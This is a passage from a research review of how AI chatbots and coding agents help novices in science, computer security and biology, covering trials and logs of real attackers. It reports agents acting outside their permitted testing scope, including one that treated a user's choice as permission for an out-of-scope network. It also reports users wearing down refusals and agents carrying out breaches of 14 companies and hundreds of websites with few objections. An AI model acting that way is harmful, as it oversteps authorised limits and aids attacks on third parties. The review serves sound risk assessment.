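A much larger study, *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026), looked at how agents reason. The study, known as Corral, ran agents more than 25,000 times on simulated tasks in eight scientific domains, combining three models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open-weight GPT-OSS-120b) with two scaffolds. Some tasks followed a known procedure, such as setting up a molecular simulation. Others required the agent to form and test hypotheses, for example to identify the substances in a sample.

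The agents did well on procedures with narrow goals and worse on tasks that were broader or required more hypothesis testing. On the broadest versions of two hypothesis-testing domains, even the best combination of model and scaffold scored below 60 per cent. The agents were also inconsistent in these two domains, where the chance of succeeding on every attempt fell below 5 per cent after four to six attempts.

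Ríos-García and colleagues then estimated how much each factor contributed to success. The percentages are shares of explained variance, the part of the differences in success that their statistical model could account for.

| Factor | Share of explained variance |
|---|---|
| Model's reasoning ability, measured on separate questions | 41.4% |
| Domain and breadth of the task | 30.1% |
| Scaffold | 1.5% |
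| Amount of detail in the tools' output and instructions | 0.1% |

The researchers conclude that the model largely determines performance and that better scaffolds alone can't fix the agents' reasoning. The first conclusion fits the results on programming tasks. But how much of the difference in performance comes from the model depends on what they compared. Their models ranged from one released in 2024 to a much stronger one from late 2025, while both scaffolds were simple loops that let the model call tools. If they had compared three similar models in very different scaffolds, the scaffolds would probably have accounted for much more of the difference. None of the models is current.

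A further experiment better supports the second conclusion. The researchers gave agents parts of earlier successful runs, which is more help than an ordinary scaffold could supply. One or two good steps improved results on procedural tasks, but on hypothesis-testing tasks agents improved only when given nearly the whole solution.

Ríos-García and colleagues also used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to classify each step of the agents' reasoning, so the figures are approximate. In 68 per cent of runs, the agent gathered evidence and then failed to use it, and in 71 per cent it never revised a belief. It changed its mind after a failed prediction in only 26 per cent. It is hard to tell whether these patterns cause failure, because unused evidence was most common on procedural tasks (82 per cent), where agents did best, and least common on hypothesis-testing tasks (60 per cent). An agent following a known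 procedure may not need to act on every result.

### Whether machine checking explains the difference

Ríos-García and colleagues argue that the way agents reason can't justify the scientific knowledge they produce. In mathematics it doesn't have to, because Lean accepts a valid proof even if the agent ignored evidence and tried 650 bad ideas before finding it. This is the best reason to expect non-experts to gain most where a machine can check the answer, since they are least able to examine the reasoning themselves.

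The evidence fits that expectation but doesn't test it directly, because none of these studies measured uplift. The tests by Epoch AI, Kirgis and colleagues, and the Corral team had no novice users. Accounts of amateur successes in mathematics come from news reports, which rarely cover failures.

Price had no machine check when he sent the proof to Barreto. GPT-5.4 Pro had simply produced a correct argument. This suggests another reason novices might gain more from models in mathematics than in open-ended research, even without a proof assistant. Developers can train models automatically on problems that a program can mark, so the models may just be better at mathematics.

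Mathematics also has ready-made questions. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, told Roytburg that machines are "abysmal" at asking questions, but an amateur can take one from Erdős's list. Ready-made questions can't be the whole difference, though, because Kirgis and colleagues gave their agents good research questions and the agents still failed.

Epoch AI's test shows that a machine check is not sufficient either. A program can measure how much a training method improves a model, but each measurement takes time and money. Sumner's agents could run thousands of numerical checks in a day and a half. An agent limited in how many training runs it can do gets far less feedback and may mistake a lucky run for progress.

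The explanation is therefore most convincing for problems that an expert has already stated precisely and whose solutions a computer can easily check. Some of Erdős's problems meet both conditions, so a novice may need little help to confirm that a proof is correct, though Price still needed Barreto to recognise that his proof was important.

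## Trials that gave people AI for security tasks

The evidence from computer security, unlike the accounts of amateurs in mathematics, includes studies that compared people working with and without AI and counted failures as well as successes. The results range from almost no gain to scores two and a half times as high. Participants ranged from novices to people with years of experience breaking into systems.

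### Chatbots in a randomised trial

AISI commissioned the largest of these trials from RAND, an American research organisation, to find out how much AI helps would-be attackers who are not experts. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues recruited 157 people and gave half of them access to AI (*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, 2026). The trial ran from September 2025 to January 2026 and compared novices with technical participants, a group that, according to RAND's follow-up report, included people with some background in security.

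The AI tools were chatbots running models such as OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The tasks formed three attack chains, each a series of questions leading through a complete attack on a practice system. Participants had eight hours.

Most of the uplift estimates were not statistically significant. On the easiest chain, the share of novices who finished was 18 percentage points higher with AI than without it. The difference for technical participants was 5 points. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI.

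The 18-point estimate is very uncertain. If 40 novices had AI and 40 did not, for example, the 95 per cent confidence interval could run from about minus 2 to plus 38 points. The difference between the estimates of 18 and 5 points is even less certain, because both estimates are uncertain. Aguirre and colleagues describe this difference as limited evidence that novices gain more.

The harder chains provide little information about uplift because the measured uplift is zero if nobody can finish a task, even if AI took people much further along it. The results for individual questions are more informative. Novices gained most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift and suggest that AI gave people some basic skills, or enough motivation to keep going, more than it improved their work at every stage.

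Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times as fast with AI as without it, compared with 1.4 times for technical participants. Neither difference was significant. The comparison leaves out everyone who failed, so random assignment no longer guarantees that the AI and non-AI groups are comparable. If AI helped some weaker novices finish, their slower times would count only in the AI group, and the true speedup could be larger than 2.2 times.

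The chatbots' safeguards also affected the result. Half of the participants with AI had a request refused at some point, and 40 per cent of those participants needed three or more follow-up messages. Someone using a model without such safeguards might have gained more.

### The same challenges with Claude Code

RAND then tried the same challenges with a coding agent. Its own researchers, rather than recruits, ran Claude Code with the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models, using simple prompts with no meaningful security knowledge. The agent solved every challenge in less than an hour, for a total of under $20. The researchers supervised it lightly and stepped in to get around hung processes.

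| | Trial | Retest |
|---|---|---|
| People | 157 recruits, half with AI | RAND researchers |
| AI tool | Chatbots | Claude Code |
| Models | o3, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and others | Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6 |
| Time | Eight hours allowed | Under an hour for each challenge |
| Harder challenges | Almost nobody succeeded | The agent solved all of them |

The people, the tool and the models all changed between the trial and the retest. The retest shows that solving the challenges no longer requires a skilled person. RAND did not report a run with the trial's models in Claude Code, so the results don't separate the effect of moving to an agent from the effect of the newer models.

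One model also benefited from another model's earlier progress on a target. RAND treats this as a security finding because it suggests that agents could exploit systems whose owners have not fully cleaned up after an earlier attack. If the retest's totals include that run, they understate what the challenge would have cost from a fresh start.

### Whether a novice could do the same

RAND concludes that people with no security expertise can now solve all of these challenges in less than an hour, provided they can install Claude Code. However, no novice took part in the retest. The researchers imitated how a novice might write a prompt, which fairly tests whether the prompt needs expertise, but they still knew that each challenge had a solution. They could also recognise a hung process, whereas a novice might wait for hours or stop a slow process that was working.

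These obstacles are small compared with the ones that defeated people in the trial, and a novice could ask a chatbot about some of them. RAND's claim is therefore plausible for these challenges, although the share of novices who would succeed is unknown. RAND also claims that unskilled novices can probably exploit many unpatched systems now or very soon. That claim has weaker support, because real systems may have no usable weakness and, as RAND points out, AI may also be strengthening their defenders.

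In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) followed 41 participants in a live student competition who had an AI assistant for 24 hours. They classed 22 as having little or no expertise in the subject, and 17 had never entered a CTF before. Novices tended to write poor prompts that left out technical details, and some kept asking for new answers in the hope that one would work. Tang and colleagues conclude that prompting often held teams back more than the models' reasoning did.

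They also ran agents without human help on the same 17 previously unpublished challenges. The best agent scored 4,900 of 7,700 points, enough for second place among the human teams, and cost about $96. An agent writes its own instructions after the first one, so a novice has fewer chances to prompt it badly. That supports RAND's extrapolation, although researchers set up these agents too.

The competition had no group without AI, so it can't measure uplift. Its results do suggest that novices differ a lot. Participants with little security expertise but a lot of AI expertise achieved competitive scores, while people with intermediate security knowledge and little AI expertise solved few challenges. However, Tang and colleagues measured AI expertise by how many security challenges a person had solved with AI, so the participants with a lot of it were not complete beginners in security.

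The most detailed record of a beginner using an agent covers only one person. Schachner and Wachter (2026) describe in *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* how one of them, a computer science student, learned to solve CTFs with CAI, Alias Robotics' security scaffold. Her only hacking experience was one university course, but she had worked in IT for about six years. After practising on other challenges, she attempted five from a national competition in Austria. The table compares her results with those of previous competitors who answered a survey.

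| Level | Competitors who solved it | Her time | Competitors' mean time | Her attempts | Competitors' mean attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 89% of 18 | 7 hours | 1.8 hours | 19 | 4.4 |
| Easy | 100% of 7 | 1 hour | 0.8 hours | 5 | 1.7 |
| Easy | 100% of 10 | 1 hour | 2.3 hours | 5 | 2.7 |
| Medium | 25% of 4 | Unsolved after 10 hours | 3.3 hours | 20 | 2.3 |
| Hard | 50% of 4 | 4 hours | 7.7 hours | 10 | 5.0 |

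She solved four of the five, a respectable result for a newcomer, but needed more attempts than the average competitor on every challenge. The beginner challenge took her so long partly because the scaffold could not use one of its tools correctly, and she had to do a calculation by hand. Someone without her background might have given up. Nobody knows how she would have done without AI. The models she used, mainly Claude 3.5 Haiku and 3.7 Sonnet, are now old.

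Her account agrees with RAND's finding about early steps. She had found CTFs intimidating because she didn't know where to begin, and she said the scaffold helped most by listing possible approaches and putting them in order. She is not an independent source, since she was both the subject and a co-author, and Alias Robotics gave the study early access to its software. The agreement is still interesting because RAND studied a much larger group with different tools.

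### Experienced testers with a coding agent

*Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial that comes closest to a real penetration test, but all 40 participants already had experience of such work. The researchers sorted them into four levels of experience, and even the lowest required practical work on penetration tests. Each group of 20 had only one person at that level and 13 in the top two.

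The researchers paired people with similar experience and randomly assigned one member of each pair to use Claude Code with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, while the other worked without AI. They chose the model partly because it could support authorised security work without frequent refusals.

Each participant had eight hours and a separate copy of a simulated company network, with one internet-facing zone and three internal zones behind it. They received an entry address and a list of what they were allowed to test. They had to decide what was worth attacking and when they had enough evidence to report a weakness, because there was no flag to find. Security experts checked the reported findings and gave each valid one between 1 and 8 points for severity. The researchers also let the same agent attempt the task once on its own.

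| | With Claude Code | Without AI | Agent alone, one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 65.95 | 26.75 | 76 |
| Median score | 56.5 | 13 | – |
| Highest score | 135 | 158 | – |
| Mean number of findings | 15.3 | 5.6 | 22 |
| Reached an internal system | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 | No |
| Acted outside the permitted scope | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 | Yes |

In 18 of the 20 pairs, the person with Claude Code had the higher score. Of the people with Claude Code, 65 per cent reached an internal system, compared with 15 per cent of those without AI. Ignoring the pairing, the 95 per cent interval for that difference runs from about 24 to 76 percentage points, so there is little doubt that the tool helped, even though the trial was small. The best score came from someone working without AI, so the tool did not replace skill entirely. People without AI also found 16 weaknesses that nobody with AI reported,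 11 of them in the two most serious categories.

On its own, the agent scored 76 points, more than most of the 20 people who used it did. Measured by points, many people seem to have made the agent perform worse. But the agent alone never got beyond the outer zone, while 13 of the 20 people did.

The recordings suggest why. Left alone, the agent kept working on one application and collected many findings there. When one participant's agent stalled on the same application, the participant directed it to another, from which it broke into the internal network. In another session, the agent reported that it had run out of options, but the participant told it to look further and it found a way in. A third participant accepted the agent's judgement that nothing more could be done, and stopped. The agent did most of the technical work, but a person often decided whether to abandon an approach or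 persist with it.

Yu and colleagues conclude that people and AI together can get further than either would alone. The comparison with people working alone supports this well, but the comparison with the agent alone is much weaker, because an agent with the same 65 per cent chance of success as the assisted participants would still fail about one run in three. More solo runs would settle the question at little cost, since the AI cost only around $7 per participant, about 5 per cent of each participant's fee of roughly $150.

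People intervened between 8 and 182 times, with a median of 44, and those who intervened more tended to score higher. For example, of two participants whose agents each used about 500 million tokens, one intervened 14 times and scored 12 points, and the other intervened 83 times and scored 135. Frequent steering may have improved the scores, but users also have more to steer when a session is going well.

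Participants using Claude Code made 505 attempts to test systems outside the permitted scope, compared with 8 by those without AI. Four of them made 87 per cent of the 505 attempts, but 11 of the other 16 also went out of scope at least once. In one case, the agent offered an out-of-scope network as a possible next step. The participant selected it, and the agent treated the choice as permission, even after it had recognised that the network was not on the original list.

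This would not hurt a criminal, but an honest tester's work is legal only with permission. If experienced testers miss such moments, novices probably will too, and novices may not even understand the list of permitted targets.

The agent also produced more false or unsupported claims. The experts rejected about 105 of the 411 findings submitted with AI (26 per cent), compared with about 27 of the 139 submitted without it (19 per cent), so the number of rejected findings almost quadrupled. In the trial, specialists with access to recordings of the work identified the bad claims, a check that a novice working alone would not have.

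### Whether beginners or experts gain more

RAND's results of 18 and 5 points suggest that novices gain more from AI than people with technical skills. *Decompiling the Synergy*, by Basque, Doria and colleagues, provides clearer evidence from reverse engineering, which means finding out what a program does without its source code. The study tested 24 self-described novices and 24 self-described experts. The novices had some experience, averaging two years compared with the experts' six.

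Each participant analysed two programs of similar difficulty, one with AI and one without. The AI was an assistant built into the analysis tool. It had functions such as summarising code, and participants could also ask it questions. It used models from 2024, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers scored each written explanation from 0 to 8 and divided the score by the minutes spent.

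By this measure, AI improved the novices' performance by 98 per cent, while the experts' barely changed. With AI, the novices no longer differed significantly from the experts, but each group had only 24 people, so this doesn't prove they were equal. The size of the gain is uncertain because the paper gives two different averages for novices without AI, 0.04 and 0.06 points per minute. Their average with AI was 0.07, so the gain would be only about 17 per cent if the second figure is correct.

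Three participants reported a nonexistent weakness because the AI had suggested it, and each spent more than three times as long as average on the code concerned. Participants who used the AI's function for finding weaknesses tended to understand the programs less well, although those who were already struggling may have used it more. Basque and colleagues conclude that the assistants of that period were useful for a first impression, but that interpreting their output still took expertise.

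Hack The Box, a company that sells security training, ran a much larger comparison in November 2025, a three-day competition with 120 teams using agents and 958 human-only teams. Its report, *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025*, found that 73 per cent of the agent teams solved at least one of the 36 challenges, compared with 46 per cent of the human-only teams. But IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) took the results to mean that agents hold beginners back.

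That headline fits only the results for speed. Hack The Box's press release (2026) reports that weaker teams with agents were 12.5 per cent slower, often because they got stuck in unproductive loops, but also that AI helped lower-ranked teams solve "meaningfully more challenges". Teams with agents solved 3.2 times as many challenges as human-only teams overall, and 1.69 times as many among the top 5 per cent. The best human-only team solved all 36 challenges, four more than the best team with agents.

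Accounts differ on whether the agent teams were faster overall. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* says they were marginally slower on average, while Hack The Box's report says they were 43 per cent faster. The time for each challenge counts only the teams that solved it, so an agent that helps a weak team slowly solve a challenge it would otherwise have failed makes the agent teams look slower.

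The ratio of 3.2 is also less impressive than it sounds, because Hack The Box averaged the ratios for individual challenges, which gives a lot of weight to challenges that hardly any human-only team solved. Suppose 40 per cent of agent teams and 20 per cent of human-only teams solve an easy challenge, while 3 per cent and 0.5 per cent solve a hard one. The ratios, 2 and 6, average 4, although nearly all the extra solutions come from the easy challenge. Among teams that solved at least one challenge, the average success rate was 27 per cent for agent teams and 16 per cent for human-only teams, a ratio of about 1.7.

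The larger weakness is that teams chose whether to compete with agents, so those that did may have been keener or more skilled. Hack The Box also ranked teams by their results in the competition and not by their earlier experience, so a "weaker" team could be novices or experts who quit early. The company has a commercial interest in the conclusion that staff need training in both security and AI.

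Some human-only teams may also have used AI without permission, which would make the true gap larger. Carnegie Mellon CyLab's *Skill or Shortcut?* reports that some participants in a student competition deployed agents in 2026, and that the organisers disqualified some of them. In a later Hack The Box competition, 17 of the top 25 teams had registered agent accounts, though Hack The Box's *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team* acknowledges that this does not prove agents caused the better results.

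### Why the results differ

These comparisons differ in nearly every respect that could affect the outcome.

| Comparison | Participants | AI tool | Period | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre and colleagues | Novices and technical participants | Chatbots | September 2025 to January 2026 | Attack chains completed |
| Yu and colleagues | Experienced penetration testers | Claude Code | 2026 | Points for valid findings |
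| Basque and colleagues | Reverse engineers with about two or six years' experience | Assistant in an analysis tool | 2024 to 2025 | Understanding per minute |
| Hack The Box | Self-selected teams | Agents | November 2025 | Challenges solved |

The type of tool probably explains much of the gap between RAND's trial and its retest, since Claude Code carries out the steps that a chatbot leaves to its user. Novices in the reverse-engineering study made large gains with a tool much like a chatbot, but participants only had to explain a program, not get anything to run. A good summary from the AI was therefore already part of the answer.

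*(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) directly compared coding agents and chatbots in ordinary programming, with 59 computer science students each using one or the other. On the first task, students with the agent sent about half as many prompts as those with the chatbot. They were productive, but they understood their code less well and had more trouble extending it. Their results also varied less with background skill. If the same happens in security, agents will narrow the gap between what novices and experts can produce, but leave novices poorly equipped to judge or fix their work.

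Newer models also account for some of the difference. Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.6 came out six months apart. At the AI Security Institute's estimated doubling time of 4.7 months, the best models' time horizon in security would have grown by a factor of about 2.4 in that period. Tang and colleagues tried four scaffolds with three Claude models, and the scaffolds' scores varied widely with the stronger models but were similarly low with the weaker ones. This suggests that models and scaffolds reinforce each other, and a good scaffold may have added little until a model could use it.

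Participants' skill alone can't explain the pattern. Technical people gained little in RAND's trial and experts gained almost nothing in the reverse-engineering study, yet experienced testers more than doubled their scores with Claude Code. The testers may have had more room to improve, since the median tester without AI scored 13 points on a network where someone else scored 158.

The choice of measure matters just as much. In Yu and colleagues' trial, all 40 participants broke into at least one system in the outer zone, so counting only that would have shown no uplift. Counting internal systems gives an uplift of 50 percentage points, and comparing mean scores gives a ratio of about 2.5. RAND's main measure, completion of a whole attack chain, had a similar limitation in the harder challenges, where it could not show a difference between groups because everyone failed.

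None of these trials gave untrained people a current agent and compared them with similar people who had none. RAND could fill this gap by repeating its trial with Claude Code in place of the chatbots. The study could be small because almost nobody finished the harder chains before. Six successes among 40 novices with the agent and none among 40 without it would be statistically significant at the usual threshold, and the retest is good reason to expect more than six successes with the agent. Novices would probably do less well on an open-ended network like Yu and colleagues', where someone often had to tell the agent to try elsewhere.

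## Trials that gave novices AI for biology tasks

A coding agent can carry out every step of an attack on a computer network, but in a biology laboratory somebody has to handle the samples. Two studies from 2026 had seemingly different results on how much AI helps novices in biology. In the first, novices with AI answered biology questions on a computer far more accurately than those who had only the internet. In the second, novices with AI completed a laboratory workflow no more often than those without it. Both studies tested chatbots from 2025, so their results are only indirect evidence about agents.

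### A large gain on computer tasks

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight et al., 2026) reports a study of 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Everyone could search the web, and people in the AI condition could also use several models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Ten participants had no scientific background and answered short questions, alternating between working with AI and without it. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program. The researchers randomly assigned each of them to one condition, usually for a single long task, with up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

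Novices with AI did better on seven of the eight sets of tasks. Their accuracy was just over 17 per cent, roughly three and a half times the 5 per cent or so without AI. The headline result, that they were 4.16 times as accurate, is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a right answer rather than the share of right answers. Its 95 per cent confidence interval is 2.63 to 6.87, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But only ten people answered the short questions, so other novices might do better or worse.

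Even with AI, novices got most questions wrong, partly because the marking was strict. On three of the tests, participants had to pick out every correct statement in a list. Guessing on a list of five statements would give a completely right answer about 3 per cent of the time, so a score of 5 per cent is not much better than guessing.

Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert comparison. On questions about human pathogens, the novices scored 41.3 per cent and the experts 31.0 per cent. On virology questions, the scores were 27.7 and 22.2 per cent. The experts scored higher on molecular biology, with 32.5 per cent to the novices' 25.3 per cent. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI, so the results don't show that a novice can match an expert who has the same tools.

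AI gave no advantage on only one task set, a long virology design problem. Novices without AI scored 58.2 per cent and those with it 53.4 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Everyone had received the main published paper on the subject, and Zhang and colleagues suspect this removed most of the searching AI would otherwise have done. The novices' instructions also accidentally left out a required section, so the result is hard to interpret.

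### Few completions in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial that involved physical work. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the safety classifiers that screen for dangerous requests. Participants had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant techniques, although half came from biological fields.

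Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. The researchers told them what to produce but not how, and assessed the samples without knowing which group had submitted them. The main measure was completion of three core tasks that together model how a laboratory makes a virus from a known genetic sequence. One was cell culture, which means keeping cells alive and growing.

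| Outcome | Internet only | With AI | Ratio | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 0.79 | 0.759 |
| Cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 | 0.059 |
| Cell culture, regular attenders only | 62.5% | 79.7% | 1.28 | 0.025 |

If two more people in the AI group had finished, that group would have been ahead on the main measure. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming that 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the AI group would finish. So few participants did that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing.

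Low statistical power can't fully explain the disagreement with the computer study, though. If AI had improved the odds of finishing by a factor of 4.16, about 23 per cent of the AI group would have finished, or 17 or 18 people instead of four. The top of the trial's confidence interval is a ratio of 2.62, which corresponds to about 17 per cent finishing. AI almost certainly helped less with this workflow than with the questions.

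Hong and colleagues divided the work into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group than of the comparison group completed the step. These results overlap, because anyone who completes a late step has usually completed the earlier ones. Using a statistical model that allows for this, the researchers estimated the probability that AI helped people progress at between 81 and 96 per cent, depending on the task. In an analysis added afterwards, they pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplies success on a typical one by 1.42. The 95 per cent interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the true effect could be a slight hindrance or a large gain.

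The clearest sign that AI helped is in cell culture, where the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. But the p-values in the table come from one-sided tests, which can detect only a benefit, and two-sided tests would roughly double the smaller ones. The comparison of regular attenders also leaves out people who dropped out, so the two groups may no longer have been alike. AI probably gave a modest boost to partial progress, but the trial doesn't show how large it was.

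### Manual skill and wrong advice

The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) compares the two results and suggests that AI may help far more with digital analysis than with physical work. There is good reason to think so, because text is a poor way to learn how to hold an instrument or what healthy cells look like, and both groups in the laboratory rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* points out that most earlier studies tested whether AI improved people's plans, although a lack of skill in carrying out procedures is one of the main barriers for novices.

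Inexperience in the laboratory may be less of a barrier than it looks. Cell culture depends heavily on manual skill, yet more than half of the internet group managed it, a much better result than the researchers had expected. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) warns biosecurity professionals against relying on such inexperience as a defence.

The participants' chat records and notebooks show that many of them failed before manual skill could matter. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, examined a core task that began with choosing materials, which could be done entirely on a computer. Of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials, the original analysis counted 56 as choosing correctly, but many of them had requested several options and then used the wrong ones. In their last attempts, only 29 of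 the 60 used materials and a method that could have worked, and 12 of those 29 succeeded.

Of the 60 participants, 31 failed at choosing an approach, and 17 of the remaining 29 failed at the laboratory work. Rodriguez and colleagues blame the models, which often gave incorrect advice, but participants may have made some of the wrong choices on their own.

This also means that physical work can't be the only explanation for the difference between the computer and laboratory results. The materials in question were DNA fragments, and the computer study's largest gain came on a coding task about DNA fragments, where novices scored 77.8 per cent with AI and 16.7 per cent without it. So novices with models of the same period did well on one digital problem and badly on another, although the tasks were different and the people in the computer study could program.

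### Time, task form and use of the tools

Test questions are already written, and the task ends with an answer. In the laboratory, participants had to decide what to ask, what information the model needed and whether a failure came from the plan or from their own handling. They had up to 156 hours, far more than people in the computer study, but the procedures took several days, so a bad suggestion could waste a lot of time. The AI group submitted its first requests for materials sooner than the internet group and got them right about equally often. With more weeks, participants might have completed some of the tasks they had partly finished.

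Use of the models also varied widely. Some members of the AI group hardly used them, while the heaviest user went through 1.4 million tokens. Forty per cent never uploaded an image, though a photograph is an obvious way to show a model what has gone wrong. Hong and colleagues suggest that better prompting might have made the models more helpful, but heavier users were no more successful at cell culture. Between the second and eighth weeks, AI users became less convinced that the models were helping them, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped.

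### Novices who hold a model back

Zhang and colleagues also gave many of the short questions to models with no human user. The models answered from a single prompt, while the novices could question several models, search the web and revise their answers. The novices still scored lower than the models on several tests.

| Test | Novices with AI | Models alone |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology | 25.3% | 49.2% |
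| Laboratory research questions | 42.2% | 60.5% |
| Human pathogens | 41.3% | 41.1% on average |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 27.8% | 10.7% on average, 21.1% for the best model |

The novices' win on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, is doubtful because a few participants found its questions online, which led the researchers to stop collecting data for that test early. The large gaps in the first two rows may be slightly unfair to the novices, who could not have known in advance which model would do best.

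The novices may have lost points by second-guessing correct answers from the models. About 83 per cent tried to verify what the models told them, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing different models' answers. Those who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. People who know little about a subject can easily reject a correct answer when they check it, though checking is normally good practice. Scale AI, which led the study with the biosecurity group SecureBio, concludes that risk depends on how people use models as well as on what the models can do.

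For work done entirely on a computer, then, a novice may do better by handing the whole task to the model, as users of coding agents do. But this helps only when the model is usually right, and a novice has little way of knowing when it is. It would not have helped the people in the laboratory whose models recommended the wrong materials. Even in the computer study, answers that AI users gave with complete confidence were right only about 45 per cent of the time. Biologists often cannot check an answer by computer, as mathematicians can with a proof, and have to run the experiment.

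### What is known about agents

Neither study establishes how much an agent would help. The closest tool to an agent was Gemini Deep Research, which participants in the computer study could use to search the web and write reports. Hong and colleagues caution that their results may not hold once developers add scaffolds or tools that automate laboratory work.

No published trial seems to have given agents to biology novices since then. The closest is a randomised study in *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), where five people tried to reproduce the computational results of 20 scientific papers. With an agent, they finished faster and recovered better when they got stuck. All five were co-authors of the study, so they were neither novices nor neutral, and they did no laboratory work.

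Tests of agents working alone suggest that a novice would still have trouble directing one. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave agents the records that real laboratories had at 20 decision points and asked them to choose the next experiment. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41 per cent of the marking criteria. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. They had the necessary knowledge, as one-sentence hints showed, but a novice probably couldn't supply such hints as an expert could. The marking assumes that the laboratory's own decision was right, though another choice might sometimes have worked as well.

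Repeating the laboratory trial with current agents would be slow but affordable. The original trial cost $1.9 million, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. One of its senior authors, writing for METR (2026), wants such trials about every six months and notes that adding another model costs little once a team has recruited participants. The same author warns that the trial may have understated what models can do in practice, partly because other developers need months to build useful tools around a new model.

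For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and people with strong forecasting records before the trial's results were known. The median forecast was that 12 per cent of the internet group and 27 per cent of the AI group would finish. After learning the results, those who answered a second survey expected only 7 per cent of an AI group to finish in a 2026 repeat, and 11 per cent in a 2030 repeat.

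Those forecasts may now be too low. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants and handle poor prompts better. If all 60 people had received good advice and succeeded at the same rate as the 29 with a workable approach, about 25 would have completed that task instead of 12. This estimate is generous because the 29 may have been more capable than the rest. Participants would also still have had to finish the other two core tasks.

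## What logs and banned accounts show about real attackers

Criminals don't take part in studies or publish their results, so most of what is known about their use of agents comes from their own mistakes and from AI companies that close their accounts. Coding agents save a log of every session, so an attacker who leaves those logs where others can read them reveals which parts of the work the attacker did and which the agent did. Several such logs surfaced in 2026.

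### A low-skilled attacker and 14 companies

The clearest case of an apparent novice breaking into real organisations came to light in June 2026. A server's owner discovered that an intruder was using the machine to attack others, copied the intruder's working directory and gave it to security researchers. OALABS Research's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* reports that the directory contained more than 1,000 Claude Code and Codex sessions and records of breaches at 14 or more companies.

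According to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies*, the attacker often gave Claude Code a vague instruction and let it work out the rest. The agent looked for weaknesses in a target, wrote the code to exploit them, checked that it had got in and collected data. After each breach, it wrote a report estimating what the stolen data might be worth. The researchers concluded that the agent supplied much of the structure and technical skill he seemed to lack.

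He was careless about his security. He ran the agents on a server he had broken into and did not fully control, which is how the logs were recovered. He also asked Claude to help edit his CV, which gave his full name, location and education, and he later confirmed his home internet address to the agent. The researchers believe he is a young man living in Ethiopia.

The logs contain no evidence that he made any money, but he could have sold data or received payments without the agents' help. The two models raised only ten objections across all the sessions, or less than one per 100 sessions. Most came when he asked how to profit from the stolen data, though he eventually got a list of suggestions.

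The researchers inferred that he was "low-skilled" from his instructions and mistakes. Experts also give agents short instructions, and competent people can be careless. Stolen copies in his files suggest that he also regularly took over other people's installations of Claude Code. But 1,000 sessions is a large sample, and the researchers found little technical direction in many of his requests, so they are probably right. If so, the case supports RAND's claim that people without security skills can probably break into many poorly maintained systems. He mainly used Claude Opus 4.5, which is older than the models in RAND's retest.

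The logs are much less informative about how reliably he could do it. The published accounts include only the successes, and fourteen breaches would be alarming from 20 attempts but unimpressive from 2,000.

### One operator and more than 1,200 websites

There is a count of attempts for one campaign run with Cairn, the open-source scaffold whose agents share their findings on a board. Cairn's operators follow the work on a web page, which some leave open to anyone. In October 2026, Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, reported in *Inside Cairn* (2026) finding more than 20 open pages that criminals were probably using. Fagerland could watch their agents at work on these pages.

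The busiest operator wrote in Chinese and had 14 of these pages. According to a Reuters report carried in Claims Journal's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026), the campaign began on 25 September. By mid-October the agents had tried to break into more than 1,200 shopping sites in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan, and succeeded at more than 100. The operator's instructions were under 100 Chinese characters long. Fagerland estimated that the campaign had used about $5,000 worth of tokens.

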